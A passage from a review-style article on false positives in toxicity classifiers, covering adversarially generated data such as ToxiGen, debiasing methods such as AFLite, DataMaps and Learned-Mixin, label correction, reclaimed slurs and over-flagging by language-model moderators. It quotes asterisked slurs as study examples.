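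A classifier also guided the writing of 14,174 statements. It was HateBERT, a version of BERT with further training on abusive posts. After harmless examples, the program favoured likely next words that also raised HateBERT's toxicity score. If this works, the sentence stays harmless, like the examples, but the classifier flags it. After toxic examples, the program favoured words that lowered the score.

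Raising the classifier's score for a sentence could also make the sentence actually toxic, so the team asked people to rate two samples of the statements, a small one based on 125 sets of examples and a larger one of 8,960 statements. The table shows how often the raters agreed with the intended label.

| Intended label | Sample | With steering | Without steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | Small | 92.1% | 95.2% |
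| Non-toxic | Large | 93.2% | 90.0% |
| Toxic | Small | 40.3% | 67.7% |
| Toxic | Large | 66.9% | 57.9% |

At least 90% of the non-toxic labels were correct, with or without steering. The toxic labels were much less reliable, and steering made them worse in one sample but not in the other. These errors matter less to anyone who needs only the counterexamples, since those are labelled non-toxic.

Steering produced somewhat more false positives. In the large sample, HateBERT wrongly flagged 15.5% of the non-toxic statements written with steering and 11.4% of those written without it. Because 98.2% of ToxiGen's statements contain no slurs or profanity, the collection is useful for identity terms but of almost no use for harmless swearing.

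Fine-tuning HateBERT on steered and unsteered statements together raised its AUC on three collections of human-written text. The AUC rose from 0.47 to 0.66 on DynaHate, and from 0.60 to 0.71 and from 0.60 to 0.67 on the other two. When Hartvigsen and colleagues trained on equal amounts of each kind separately, the steered statements did no better than the unsteered ones. On DynaHate, the AUC was 0.54 with steered statements and 0.59 with unsteered ones, and on the other two collections it differed by 0.01. HateBERT seems to have improved more because the text was new than because some of it was written to fool the classifier.

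Later collections of this type need checking before anyone reuses them as counterexamples. In *LLM in the Loop*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) used a language model to help produce more than 8,000 pairs of a hateful text and a non-hateful rewrite, meant for training systems that rewrite text. Removing the slur is often the easiest way to make a sentence non-hateful, and a classifier trained on pairs made that way would again learn to treat slurs as a sign of toxicity.

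### Do the tricks carry over to ordinary posts?

People who are trying to fool a classifier write differently from people who are chatting. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested whether this matters by randomly assigning people to write questions about Wikipedia passages, either to fool a question-answering model or without seeing a model. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial questions than models trained on the ordinary questions, but worse on ordinary questions from other datasets. BERT did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside datasets when trained on the ordinary questions.

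The writers had learned to avoid the kinds of questions the model answered well. In validation sets of equal size, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of the questions that had fooled BERT. Something similar could happen with toxicity if a classifier already handled most cheerful swearing correctly. Writers would stop supplying it, and the next version would have fewer examples of it to learn from.

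Kaushik and colleagues also found that a random selection of the adversarial writers' questions usually made better training data than only the questions that had fooled the model. This supports keeping attempts that fail to fool the model, as DynaHate does. Mixing the new questions with the original training data closed part of the gap.

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, replied that earlier studies had stopped too soon. They ran 20 rounds on a task in which a model decides whether a statement follows from a passage. Ordinary data gave better results for the first four rounds. After 20, the model trained on adversarial data made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, on a test set that experts had written without trying to fool any model. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary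 one, but a few of them improved the model more than many ordinary ones did.

This reply is limited because all the examples were about the same ten passages, and the adversarial data gave no advantage on test sets from other sources. Results on those outside test sets are more relevant to moderation, because users' posts aren't limited to ten subjects.

There is less evidence on toxicity itself. Dinan and colleagues tested on ordinary comments and found more false positives, but their writers had supplied no counterexamples. Vidgen and colleagues had many counterexamples but tested only on their own entries and HateCheck. They found that performance fell substantially on entries by annotators whose work was not in the training data, so the classifier had partly learned the habits of particular writers. The missing experiment is to train a classifier on DynaHate's harmless entries and then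 measure its false positive rate on real posts that contain trigger words.

### Do the examples fit only one classifier?

Examples that fool one classifier may be easy for another. In ToxiGen, before any fine-tuning, HateBERT had an AUC of 0.72 on the unsteered test statements but only 0.44 on the steered ones, which the program had written to fool HateBERT. The AUC of a RoBERTa classifier that played no part in the steering fell only from 0.65 to 0.59, so most of the added difficulty was specific to HateBERT.

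However, how difficult examples are for a new model doesn't determine how useful they are for training it. Wallace and colleagues used their data to train ALBERT, which had not been used in collecting the data. It reached 85.8% accuracy with the adversarial data and 83.1% with the ordinary data, a smaller advantage than for the original model. Nobody has run the equivalent test with DynaHate, whose four rounds all used RoBERTa. Such a test would be useful now that many sites have to replace Perspective.

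### Mislabelled and disputed texts among the hard cases

A classifier can also appear to misjudge a text because the text's label is wrong. As real mistakes become rarer, wrong labels account for a larger share of the apparent ones.

ToxiGen allows a rough estimate of how many labels would be wrong if a collector kept only the flagged statements as counterexamples. Of 1,000 steered statements labelled non-toxic, raters would judge about 932 harmless and 68 not. HateBERT flags 15.5% of the harmless ones, or about 145. If it also flags 73% of the other 68, as it did with unsteered toxic statements, that adds 50. About a quarter of the 195 flagged statements would then have the wrong label, compared with 7% of the original 1,000.

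The pattern also appears in posts that nobody wrote to fool a classifier. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 HateXplain posts on which a classifier had contradicted the label. They judged 335 of the labels (56%) problematic, including some "normal" labels on posts that insulted a group. They did not review posts on which the classifier and the label agreed, so the rate of problematic labels among those posts is unknown. For a loose comparison, four people relabelled 91 German newspaper comments for *Digital Guardians* (2025). Each disagreed with 16 to 26 of the existing labels (18% to 29%), but all four rejected the same label on only five comments.

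Many hard cases are disputed rather than mislabelled. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) found that BERT classified about 80% of HateXplain posts correctly when the annotators agreed and about 58% when they disagreed. In a collection with equal numbers of agreed and disputed posts, two thirds of the classifier's errors would be on disputed posts. But 43% of the disagreements were about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. A toxicity classifier should flag both, so these disputes would produce few false counterexamples.

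The usual way to catch wrong labels is to have more people check each text. Wallace and colleagues kept an example only if three workers agreed on its label, or four out of five after a disagreement, and paid the bonus for fooling the model only if the example passed. They discarded 37% of the adversarial examples and 30% of the ordinary ones. Vidgen and colleagues sent doubtful entries to experts, between 760 and about 1,000 in each round. Still, chance-corrected agreement among their annotators fell from 0.815 in the second round to 0.52 in the fourth, as the entries became subtler and closer to real posts. Stricter checking would have removed more wrong labels, but also some of the harmless texts that are hardest to recognise.

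ToxiGen skipped such checks for most of its statements and gave each one the label of the examples that prompted it. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), which relabelled statements from five datasets, describes ToxiGen's labels as "particularly noisy" for this reason. Developers still use the collection and its classifier to test new language models, as in *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025). In such a test, any false positive by the classifier counts as toxic output from the language model.

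## Selecting, reweighting or relabelling existing data

New counterexamples take time to collect or write. A developer who already has a large labelled dataset can instead discard the posts that teach the shortcut, give them less weight, or correct their labels. Zhou and colleagues tested methods of each kind on toxicity data. Most of these methods were developed for other tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

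### Discarding posts that are easy to predict

AFLite, an algorithm that Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, analysed in detail, discards examples that very simple classifiers get right. For toxicity data it works as follows:

1. Train a language model on a small random sample of the posts, then set that sample aside. Use the model to turn every other post into a list of numbers.
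2. Split these posts at random into two parts. Fit a linear classifier to one part and have it label the other. Repeat this with many different splits.
3. Give each post a predictability score, the share of these predictions that matched its label.
4. Discard the posts with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, as long as they exceed a set threshold.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the dataset has shrunk to the chosen size or too few posts exceed the threshold.

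Suppose AFLite's linear classifiers label "F*ck off" correctly in 49 of 50 predictions and "This is f*cking awesome" in 10 of 50. The posts score 0.98 and 0.2, so AFLite removes the first and keeps the second. As it removes more posts like the first, swear words become less predictive of the label. AFLite doesn't need a list of trigger words, because it chooses which posts to remove by how predictable their labels are.

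DataMaps, the method of Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, sorts posts by how the full model's confidence develops during training. Let E be the number of passes through the training data and pₑ the probability that the model gives to the post's label after pass e. Each post then has a confidence μ and a variability σ:

μ = (1/E) Σ pₑ

σ = √((1/E) Σ (pₑ − μ)²)

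The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Post | Label | Probability of that label after five passes | μ | σ | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "F*ck off" | Toxic | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | Easy |
| "This is f*cking awesome" | Non-toxic | 0.10, 0.40, 0.80, 0.30, 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Ambiguous |
| "Good morning, everyone" | Toxic, by mistake | 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | Hard |

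"Ambiguous" here means that the model's predictions fluctuate during training, whether or not annotators disagree. The third row shows the risk of keeping hard examples, since Swayamdipta and colleagues found that many of them are mislabelled.

Both methods had worked on other tasks. In one, models had to work out what a missing word in a sentence refers to. A model trained on only the most ambiguous third of the data scored 87.6% on an outside test set, compared with 86.0% for one trained on all of it. But training failed when Swayamdipta and colleagues kept only ambiguous examples that made up less than about a quarter of the data, so a model seems to need some easy examples as well.

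### Training beside a model that sees only trigger words

Learned-Mixin keeps all the posts. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) first train a helper model that can use only the shortcut. They then train the main model together with this helper, so that the main model gains little from learning the same shortcut. They discard the helper after training.

Let b be the helper's probabilities for the labels and p the main model's. Training adjusts the main model to improve the combined prediction:

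p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b)

Softmax rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The main model learns the factor g(x), which sets how much weight the helper's prediction gets on post x.

The one-word model of Founta's tweets shows why this weakens the shortcut. A helper that uses only keywords gives a post with a keyword an 83% probability of being toxic. If g(x) is 1 and the main model starts at 50%, the combined prediction is already 83%. At that level, the toxic posts and the counterexamples have equal and opposite effects on the main model's training. The main model therefore learns nothing from the keyword alone and can improve only by using the rest of the post.

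The main model could still set g(x) to zero and learn the shortcut itself. To discourage this, Clark and colleagues add a penalty that grows as the helper's part of the prediction becomes less confident. They tuned the strength of the penalty on their test sets, so their results probably overstate how well this version works.

They also describe a simpler alternative, which gives each example a weight of 1 minus the probability that the helper assigns to its label. In Founta's data, a counterexample would get a weight of 0.83 and a toxic post with a keyword 0.17. The 5,517 counterexamples and the 26,428 toxic posts would then have the same total weight, as if the dataset had gained about 20,900 counterexamples. But reweighting adds no new contexts, so any kind of harmless swearing missing from the data stays missing.

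### Results on Founta's tweets

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on Founta's tweets, leaving out spam and merging "abusive" and "hateful" into one toxic class. With AFLite and with DataMaps, they selected a third of the training data, keeping the proportion of toxic tweets the same, and they used a random third as a control. They ran each experiment three times.

They built two Learned-Mixin classifiers, one with a helper that counted only profanity and one with a helper that counted all trigger words. Helpers that counted only identity terms or only slurs were too inaccurate to use, because each kind of word appears in little more than 4% of the training tweets.

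| Training | Accuracy | False positive rate, identity terms | False positive rate, slurs | False positive rate, profanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 94.21% | 10.24% | 85.71% | 64.72% |
| Learned-Mixin, profanity | 89.65% | 13.99% | 85.71% | 43.74% |
| Learned-Mixin, all trigger words | 90.44% | 11.15% | 71.43% | 44.55% |
| Random third | 94.07% | 9.33% | 83.33% | 67.15% |
| AFLite third | 93.86% | 11.26% | 85.71% | 67.97% |
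| Ambiguous third | 94.33% | 7.39% | 85.71% | 64.39% |
| Hard third | 94.50% | 6.26% | 85.71% | 61.95% |
| Easy third | 94.00% | 5.92% | 83.33% | 60.33% |

The slur figures show very little, because they seem to rest on about 14 non-toxic tweets. Zhou and colleagues report 553 test tweets with slurs but not how many were non-toxic. The percentages suggest 14: 85.71% is 12 out of 14, 71.43% is 10 out of 14, and 83.33% is the average of three runs with 12, 12 and 11 errors. The published F1 scores also fit 14 but not larger multiples such as 28. The fall to 71.43%, which the paper counts as part of a large reduction, is then a difference of two tweets.

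By the same reasoning, the test set has about 293 non-toxic tweets with identity terms and 205 with profanity. Training on the ambiguous third reduced the number wrongly flagged from about 30 to 22 for identity terms, but only from about 133 to 132 for profanity. Filtering only slightly weakened the correlation between profanity and the toxicity label, from 0.67 in the full data to 0.58 in the ambiguous third. The correlation for identity terms was already weak, at 0.04, and fell to 0.01.

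Even the gain for identity terms may mostly come from the classifier flagging fewer tweets. Judging from the F1 scores, among tweets with identity terms, the classifier trained on the random third wrongly flagged about 27 and missed about 37 toxic ones. The one trained on the ambiguous third wrongly flagged about 22 and missed about 43. A higher threshold for flagging might have had the same effect.

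This would also help explain the strangest result in the table. Profanity correlates with the label more strongly in the easy third (0.77) than in the full data, yet the classifier trained on the easy third had the lowest false positive rate of those trained on filtered data, for both identity terms and profanity. A weaker correlation in the training data therefore doesn't guarantee fewer false positives. Among tweets with identity terms, this classifier wrongly flagged about 13 fewer than the one trained on all the data but missed about 26 more toxic ones, so a lower false positive rate doesn't necessarily mean that a classifier uses context better.

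Learned-Mixin was the only method that substantially cut the false positive rate for profanity, to about 44%. With the profanity helper, the classifier flagged about 43 fewer harmless tweets with profanity, but its F1 score implies that it missed more than 500 additional toxic tweets. It also flagged more harmless tweets with identity terms, perhaps because it had started relying on other shortcuts. When Zhou and colleagues put the helpers back for testing, accuracy returned to about 94%, so most of the lost accuracy came from ignoring the trigger words.

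Some of those 500 tweets may not have been toxic, since Founta's annotators tended to label tweets by their swear words. Zhou and colleagues found several doubtful labels in the test set. One tweet labelled toxic was by someone complaining of being so annoying that "I even p*ss myself off". The classifier trained on the easy third flagged it, while the one trained on the hard third labelled it harmless, which counted as an error. A classifier can therefore gain some accuracy on such a test set by treating swear words as toxic.

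They also used Dinan and colleagues' test set of toxic messages, which workers had written and a classifier had missed. Almost none of the messages contained swear words. Learned-Mixin recognised them better than ordinary training did, but the filters did not, and every version did poorly.

The results did not carry over well to Davidson's tweets, nearly all of which contain a keyword. Learned-Mixin raised the false positive rate on these tweets from 25.0% to 28.6% for identity terms and from 63.6% to 72.7% for profanity. Each increase could reflect just one more wrongly flagged tweet, so these results are not evidence of either harm or benefit.

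### Reweighting and unlearning identity groups

Weights can also depend on which group a comment mentions. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 160,000 of the forum comments that Borkan and colleagues released. Surana gave a comment more weight when fewer others shared both its label and the first identity it mentioned.

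BPSN AUC falls when a classifier scores harmless comments about a group higher than toxic comments about other things. It improved for all eight groups tested, and the table shows three of them.

| Group mentioned | BPSN AUC, ordinary | BPSN AUC, reweighted | Harmless comments above 0.9, ordinary | Harmless comments above 0.9, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay or lesbian people | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.0% | 6.4% |
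| Muslims | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.5% | 5.4% |
| White people | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.5% | 10.4% |

Most harmless comments got lower scores after reweighting, but a few moved to the top of the scale. For example, "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks" rose from 0.68 to 0.99. A site that removes only comments scoring above 0.9 would therefore have removed more harmless comments after reweighting, despite the better AUC. The numbers are small, and 6.4% is probably six comments. One possible reason for the higher scores is that toxic comments about a group are usually rarer than harmless ones, so each toxic comment gets a larger weight and the classifier may memorise its wording.

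Reweighting also made toxic comments about identity groups harder to catch. BNSP AUC falls when toxic comments about a group score below harmless comments about other things. It dropped for all four groups with enough toxic comments to measure it, including from 0.95 to 0.83 for white people.

Another approach makes the classifier unlearn which group a comment mentions. Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024), in *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, trained an additional classifier to recognise the group from BERT's internal representation, while adjusting that representation to make the group harder to recognise. BERT could still learn that a comment mentioned *some* group.

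The correction left the F1 score for toxicity at 0.64, whereas masking words associated with the groups lowered it to 0.55. But the F1 score for recognising the specific group was only 0.07 with ordinary training and 0.08 with the correction, so it isn't clear how much there was to unlearn.

### Methods that need no word list

Learned-Mixin depends on someone listing the right trigger words, and so does Kennedy and colleagues' penalty on the importance of identity terms. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, avoid the list by training the classifier to use more context for every word.

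BERT updates its representation of each word by taking a weighted mix of all the words in the post. These attention weights add up to 1. If "girl" draws almost entirely on itself, the surrounding words can hardly change how the classifier treats it. Entropy measures how widely word i spreads its attention:

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ log aᵢⱼ

Here aᵢⱼ is the weight that word i gives to word j. In a four-word post, weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.17, and four equal weights give 1.39, the maximum. Training then minimises

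L = L′ − α Σ H

where L′ is the ordinary classification loss, the sum adds up the average entropy in each of BERT's layers, and α sets how strongly training favours wide attention.

On template sentences about women, this method raised the BPSN AUC of a misogyny classifier from 0.67 to 0.75, while its F1 score on ordinary English tweets stayed at about 0.7. Kennedy and colleagues' penalty raised the AUC to 0.77 but lowered F1 on the tweets to 0.60. When Attanasio and colleagues removed "woman" and "women" from the penalty's word list, the AUC fell back to 0.67, which shows how much a list-based method depends on its list. On Italian templates, no version did better than chance.

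Again, a higher AUC did not mean fewer wrong flags. The F1 scores on the English templates imply that the false positive rate stayed at roughly 56% and that the classifier improved by catching more hateful sentences. On a third dataset, where 88% of the training tweets were hateful, the BPSN AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.71, but the F1 scores on the templates were close to those of a classifier that flags everything. A site would therefore have had to choose a new threshold to benefit.

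The evidence from real tweets is more encouraging for trigger words, though it consists mainly of examples. The new classifier did not flag "I'm just a sk*nk for understanding the basics of life!", which ordinary BERT had flagged. It also did not flag "F*ck you p*ssy", which was correct for a misogyny dataset because the tweet was addressed to a man, but a toxicity classifier should flag it.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated the search for shortcuts instead. A language model read unlabelled comments and proposed patterns as short pieces of code. The researchers kept the patterns that predicted a label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then edited comments to remove each pattern without changing the correct label, and the researchers checked whether the classifier's prediction changed.

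When applied to Borkan and colleagues' comments, this produced ten patterns, six of which contained identity terms. One of the others was derogatory language, which is relevant to toxicity, so a person should review the list before anyone trains a classifier to disregard the patterns on it.

For nine of the ten patterns, BERT's predictions also changed when the language model removed only that pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained only BERT's final layer, on data balanced so that each of these nine patterns was equally common in toxic and non-toxic comments. They divided the test comments into 16 groups, the toxic and the non-toxic comments about each of eight identities. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. The worst group may be one of the toxic groups, so the gain could reflect fewer missed toxic comments rather than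 fewer false positives.

They also tried a simpler relative of Learned-Mixin, first with a helper that was given the same nine patterns and then with one that was given only insults. For all eight identities, the main model trained with the nine-pattern helper was more accurate on harmless comments but less accurate on toxic ones. Zhou and colleagues' classifiers also missed more abuse when they flagged fewer harmless posts.

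### Correcting the labels

None of these methods changes a wrong label. If annotators called a friendly tweet toxic because of its dialect, a filter may keep the tweet, and a reweighting method may even give it more influence. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a study of classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets. All of the classifiers flagged African American English (AAE) more often than standard American English, so the problem isn't limited to Founta's labels.

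Zhou and colleagues tested relabelling on this dialect. They gave GPT-3 four example translations and had it rewrite AAE tweets in the English more typical of white Americans. If a tweet had a toxic label but a classifier classified its translation as non-toxic, they changed the label to non-toxic. For example, "Retweet if you f*ck with this!!!!" became "Retweet if you like this!" and was relabelled non-toxic. They relabelled 954 of 8,260 toxic AAE tweets. Three of the researchers checked 50 of these and agreed with 84% of the changes on average.

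The table compares RoBERTa-large trained on the relabelled data with the other versions. The last two columns come from 12,000 tweets by people who had stated their race. These tweets had no toxicity labels, so comparing the two groups assumes that both write toxic tweets equally often.

| Training | False positive rate, AAE | White authors' tweets flagged | African American authors' tweets flagged |
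|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 16.84% | 7.24% | 12.61% |
| Learned-Mixin, dialect | 16.07% | 7.50% | 12.55% |
| Random third | 16.67% | 8.28% | 13.24% |
| AFLite third | 16.84% | 7.32% | 11.64% |
| Ambiguous third | 15.99% | 6.75% | 12.17% |
| Hard third | 13.71% | 6.36% | 11.67% |
| Easy third | 19.46% | 8.46% | 16.30% |
| Relabelled data | 12.69% | 6.93% | 10.60% |

Relabelling gave the lowest false positive rate on AAE and the smallest gap between the two groups of authors. F1 on the whole test set fell by only 0.7 points, and some of that loss may come from predictions that differ from biased test labels. Zhou and colleagues conclude that correcting labels works better than trying to debias a model trained on biased ones.

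That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment only partly supports it. The false positive rates appear to be based on about 394 harmless AAE tweets, so the classifier trained on relabelled data wrongly flagged about four fewer tweets than the one trained on the hard third. Every change was also from toxic to non-toxic, which would make a classifier flag fewer AAE tweets even if some of the new labels were wrong. Relabelling 954 randomly chosen AAE tweets as non-toxic, as a control, would have shown how much the choice of tweets mattered. Zhou and colleagues give no separate results for harmless posts with identity terms, slurs or profanity after relabelling, so its effect on those posts remains untested.

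The translations could also remove the disputed words. GPT-3 turned "That n*gga needs anger management" into "That guy needs anger management", so the new label may reflect the removal of the slur as much as the change of dialect. Zhou and colleagues warn against using their procedure in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably been trained on little AAE, and recommend recruiting AAE speakers as annotators.

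Developers have since begun using language models to relabel safety data on a larger scale. For *Protect* (2025), a set of safety filters for companies' language models, a model explained its judgment of each example and proposed a label, and the researchers audited samples of the changes. They allowed corrections to text labels in both directions, which avoids the one-sided leniency of Zhou and colleagues' experiment. But if the relabelling model itself reacts to trigger words, it could reintroduce the shortcut into the data, and auditors would have to check posts containing those words specifically to notice.

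Where labels are wrong, correcting one does more than adding a counterexample, because it both removes a post with a trigger word from those labelled toxic and adds it to those labelled harmless. In the one-word model of Founta's tweets, making a post with a keyword as likely to be normal as toxic takes about 20,900 new counterexamples but only about 10,500 corrected labels. Those corrections would still change 40% of the toxic labels on posts with a keyword. Errors on that scale are conceivable, at least among replies, since Menini and colleagues' annotators labelled 44% fewer tweets abusive once they could read the conversation.

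## Reclaimed slurs and language-model moderators

Correcting a label assumes that the post has a correct one. The tweet "this n*gga DOUBLED DOWN????" probably just expresses astonishment if the writer is Black and talking about a friend, but many readers would object to the word if the writer is white. A toxicity classifier usually receives only the text, which is identical in both cases.

### When the text does not settle the label

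The probability that a post deserves a flag can be written as a sum over the people who might have written it:

P(flag | text) = Σ P(writer's group | text) × P(flag | text, writer's group)

Suppose that Black people write 70% of the tweets with a given wording, and that a site allows only Black people to use it. A text-only classifier can do no better than give each of these tweets a 30% probability of breaking the rule. With a flagging threshold of 0.5, it passes them all, including the 30% that break the rule. With a threshold of 0.2, it flags them all, and 70% of the flags are wrong.

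Counterexamples can't remove this error, because it doesn't come from a shortcut. At best they bring the classifier's estimate closer to the real mix of writers, but they can also push it too far. For example, a developer who adds a thousand harmless uses of a slur and no hostile ones teaches the classifier a mix that may not exist on the site.

Many reclaimed uses contain clues about the writer, such as "I" or "my friends and I", and most of the sentences about reclaimed slurs in HateCheck are of this kind. The problem is worst for short posts about somebody else.

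Even when careful annotators know who wrote a post, they can disagree about whether it is toxic. Datasets usually resolve this by majority vote. If 60% of a community considers a post harmless, a majority of five randomly chosen members will label it harmless 68% of the time and toxic 32% of the time. The finished dataset doesn't show whether the vote was split or unanimous.

The vote also depends on who is on the panel. Suppose that 80% of the targeted group and 30% of everyone else consider a post harmless. A panel of five group members would label it harmless by majority vote 94% of the time. A panel of one member and four outsiders would do so only 30% of the time, even if the member is well informed and the outsiders are guessing.

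One remedy is to recruit annotators from the targeted group, as Zhou and colleagues recommended for African American English. This produces reliable labels only if the group's members largely agree with each other.

### What members of the targeted groups want flagged

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, published in April 2026, tested this on 300 posts, 100 each for the slurs "b*tch", "f*ggot" and "n*gger" and their variants, including the reclaimed spelling "n*gga". The researchers recruited annotators through Women in ML, Queer in AI and Black in AI, three networks for people who work on AI. Nine people completed the task for "b*tch" and six for each of the other slurs. All belonged to a community that has reclaimed the slur they judged.

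Each annotator answered seven questions about a post:

1. If the writer belongs to the group, does the slur express pride, camaraderie or neither?
2. Without assuming anything about the writer, is the use derogatory?
3. At whom is the slur directed?
4. In what context does it appear, for example a quotation, sarcasm or a discussion of the slur?
5. Is there a secondary context? (This question was optional.)
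6. If the writer belongs to the group, should a moderation model report the post as hate speech?
7. If the writer does not belong to the group, should the model report it?

The sixth and seventh questions are the most useful for moderation, because they separate uncertainty about the writer from disagreement about the rule. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

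| Question | "b*tch" | "f*ggot" | "n*gger", "n*gga" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derogatory? | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Pride, camaraderie or neither? | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Reclaimed or not? (pride and camaraderie merged) | 0.21 | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| Report, if the writer is in the group? | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Report, if the writer is not? | 0.25 | 0.24 | −0.06 |

Annotators who shared an identity often gave different answers. Even after the researchers merged the two kinds of reclamation, all the annotators for a slur agreed on only 11% to 13% of its posts. Six people who each answered "reclaimed" at random 70% of the time would all agree about as often.

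Alpha can also be low when nearly everyone gives the same answer. If 90% of all answers are "yes", two answers picked at random differ only 18% of the time, so alpha is 0 if two answers about the same post also differ 18% of the time. This may explain the −0.06 in the last row, if most annotators wanted nearly all posts with the anti-Black slur reported when the writer was not Black.

Some disagreements came from missing background. Two people chose opposite contexts for a tweet that began "B*tches want a lemonade moment so bad", because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other saw no meaning in it. Other disagreements were about who may reclaim a word. A trans interviewee did not use "f*ggot" because they regarded it as belonging mainly to cisgender gay men. To someone with that view, the condition "the writer belongs to the group" is unclear.

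The researchers interpret the disagreement as a real feature of these communities. That is plausible, but the annotators received no training, some spoke English as a second language, and nobody tested whether clearer instructions would have helped. The study based its questions about context on categories of slur usage from Kurrek and colleagues, who had reached a corrected agreement of 0.60 with their annotators. The posts were also unusual. *Policy Over Purpose*, a later study that uses the same collection, reports that 141 of the 300 came from DynaHate, whose annotators wrote texts to fool a classifier. Those posts had no ordinary user whose intention an annotator could recover.

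### Wishes compared with Perspective's scores

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* compares the share of annotators who wanted each post reported with Perspective's identity attack score for that post, then averages the absolute differences across posts.

| Slur | Average gap, if the writer is in the group | Average gap, if the writer is not |
|---|---|---|
| "b*tch" | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| "f*ggot" | 0.31 | 0.30 |
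| "n*gger", "n*gga" | 0.42 | 0.14 |

Perspective's scores for posts containing the anti-Black slur fitted what annotators wanted only when they imagined that the writer was not Black. No post with this slur scored below 0.40. "This n*gga DOUBLED DOWN????" scored at least 0.73, though few if any annotators wanted it reported when they imagined a Black writer.

Part of every gap is noise, because the panels are small. If exactly half of a community wants a post reported and a classifier scores it at a perfect 0.5, the share among six random members will differ from that score by 0.16 on average. The gap of 0.14 is therefore about as small as can be expected for heavily disputed posts, but the gap of 0.42 is far too large for noise alone to explain.

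Some scores for posts with "f*ggot" were too high and others too low. Perspective gave at least 0.70 to "Smoking 20 f*gs at once is insanity", where the word means cigarettes. But it gave at most 0.10 to a post telling someone to "Shut up F*g bag", which nearly all annotators wanted reported if the writer was not in the group the slur targets. Lowering the scores of all posts with the slur would correct the first error but make errors like the second more common.

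### Do language models still react to the words?

Language models, the likely successors to Perspective, are trained on far more ordinary swearing than any labelled dataset contains, so one might expect them to rely less on trigger words.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, using comments that human annotators had judged benign. They used a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, to sort the comments by whether they contained offensive terms, then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether each comment was toxic. The table shows the results when GPT-4o had to answer yes or no.

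| Dataset | What the human labels cover | Flagged, with offensive terms | Flagged, without offensive terms | Share of wrong flags without offensive terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsHate | Hate speech | 73.2% of 4,264 | 7.9% of 13,605 | 26% |
| SBIC | Offensiveness | 35.8% of 6,462 | 7.2% of 23,457 | 42% |
| Civil Comments | Toxicity | 48.8% of 1,381 | 5.6% of 28,619 | 70% |

GPT-4o was five to nine times as likely to flag a benign comment if it contained an offensive term. Ten other models showed the same tendency on Civil Comments, the news-site comments that Borkan and colleagues released. The ten included versions of GPT, Claude, Llama, Mistral and Gemma from 2023 and 2024. Larger models generally made fewer errors than smaller ones from the same family, and commercial models made fewer than open ones.

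Offensive terms do not explain all the errors. Wang and colleagues write that roughly half of GPT-4o's false positives contained no offensive terms, although their counts give 42% across the three datasets. That share was 24% when GPT-4o rated toxicity from 1 to 5 and only ratings of 4 or 5 counted as flags.

The share of wrong flags that involve offensive terms depends heavily on how common those terms are. In Civil Comments, fewer than 5% of the benign comments contained one, so most wrong flags fell on comments without one, despite their much lower error rate. If GPT-4o had flagged both kinds of benign comment at 5.6%, its wrong flags would have dropped 26%, from about 2,280 to 1,680. That is roughly the largest reduction a site with similar comments could get by correcting how the model responds to offensive terms.

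The IsHate figure probably overstates the problem. IsHate's annotators looked for hate speech, so a crude personal insult counts as benign, even though GPT-4o would be right to call it toxic. Civil Comments gives a fairer comparison because its labels cover toxicity. But its comments with offensive terms may also have been harsher in other ways, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether removing the terms changed the verdicts.

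Some of the other errors are disputable too. GPT-4 Turbo flagged "Silence would suit you better", which is labeled benign in the dataset but reads like a put-down. As with reclaimed slurs, the right label depends on who said it to whom.

### Who the model imagines is speaking

Wang and colleagues suspected that models fill in this missing context with stereotyped situations. They gave three models benign comments of fewer than ten words, none containing offensive terms, and asked who had most likely written each one and in what situation. For "Silence would suit you better", GPT-4 Turbo described a participant in a heated online debate.

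They then used a program that measures similarity of meaning to compare a topic, such as politics, with both the comment and the imagined situation:

gap = similarity(topic, situation) − similarity(topic, comment)

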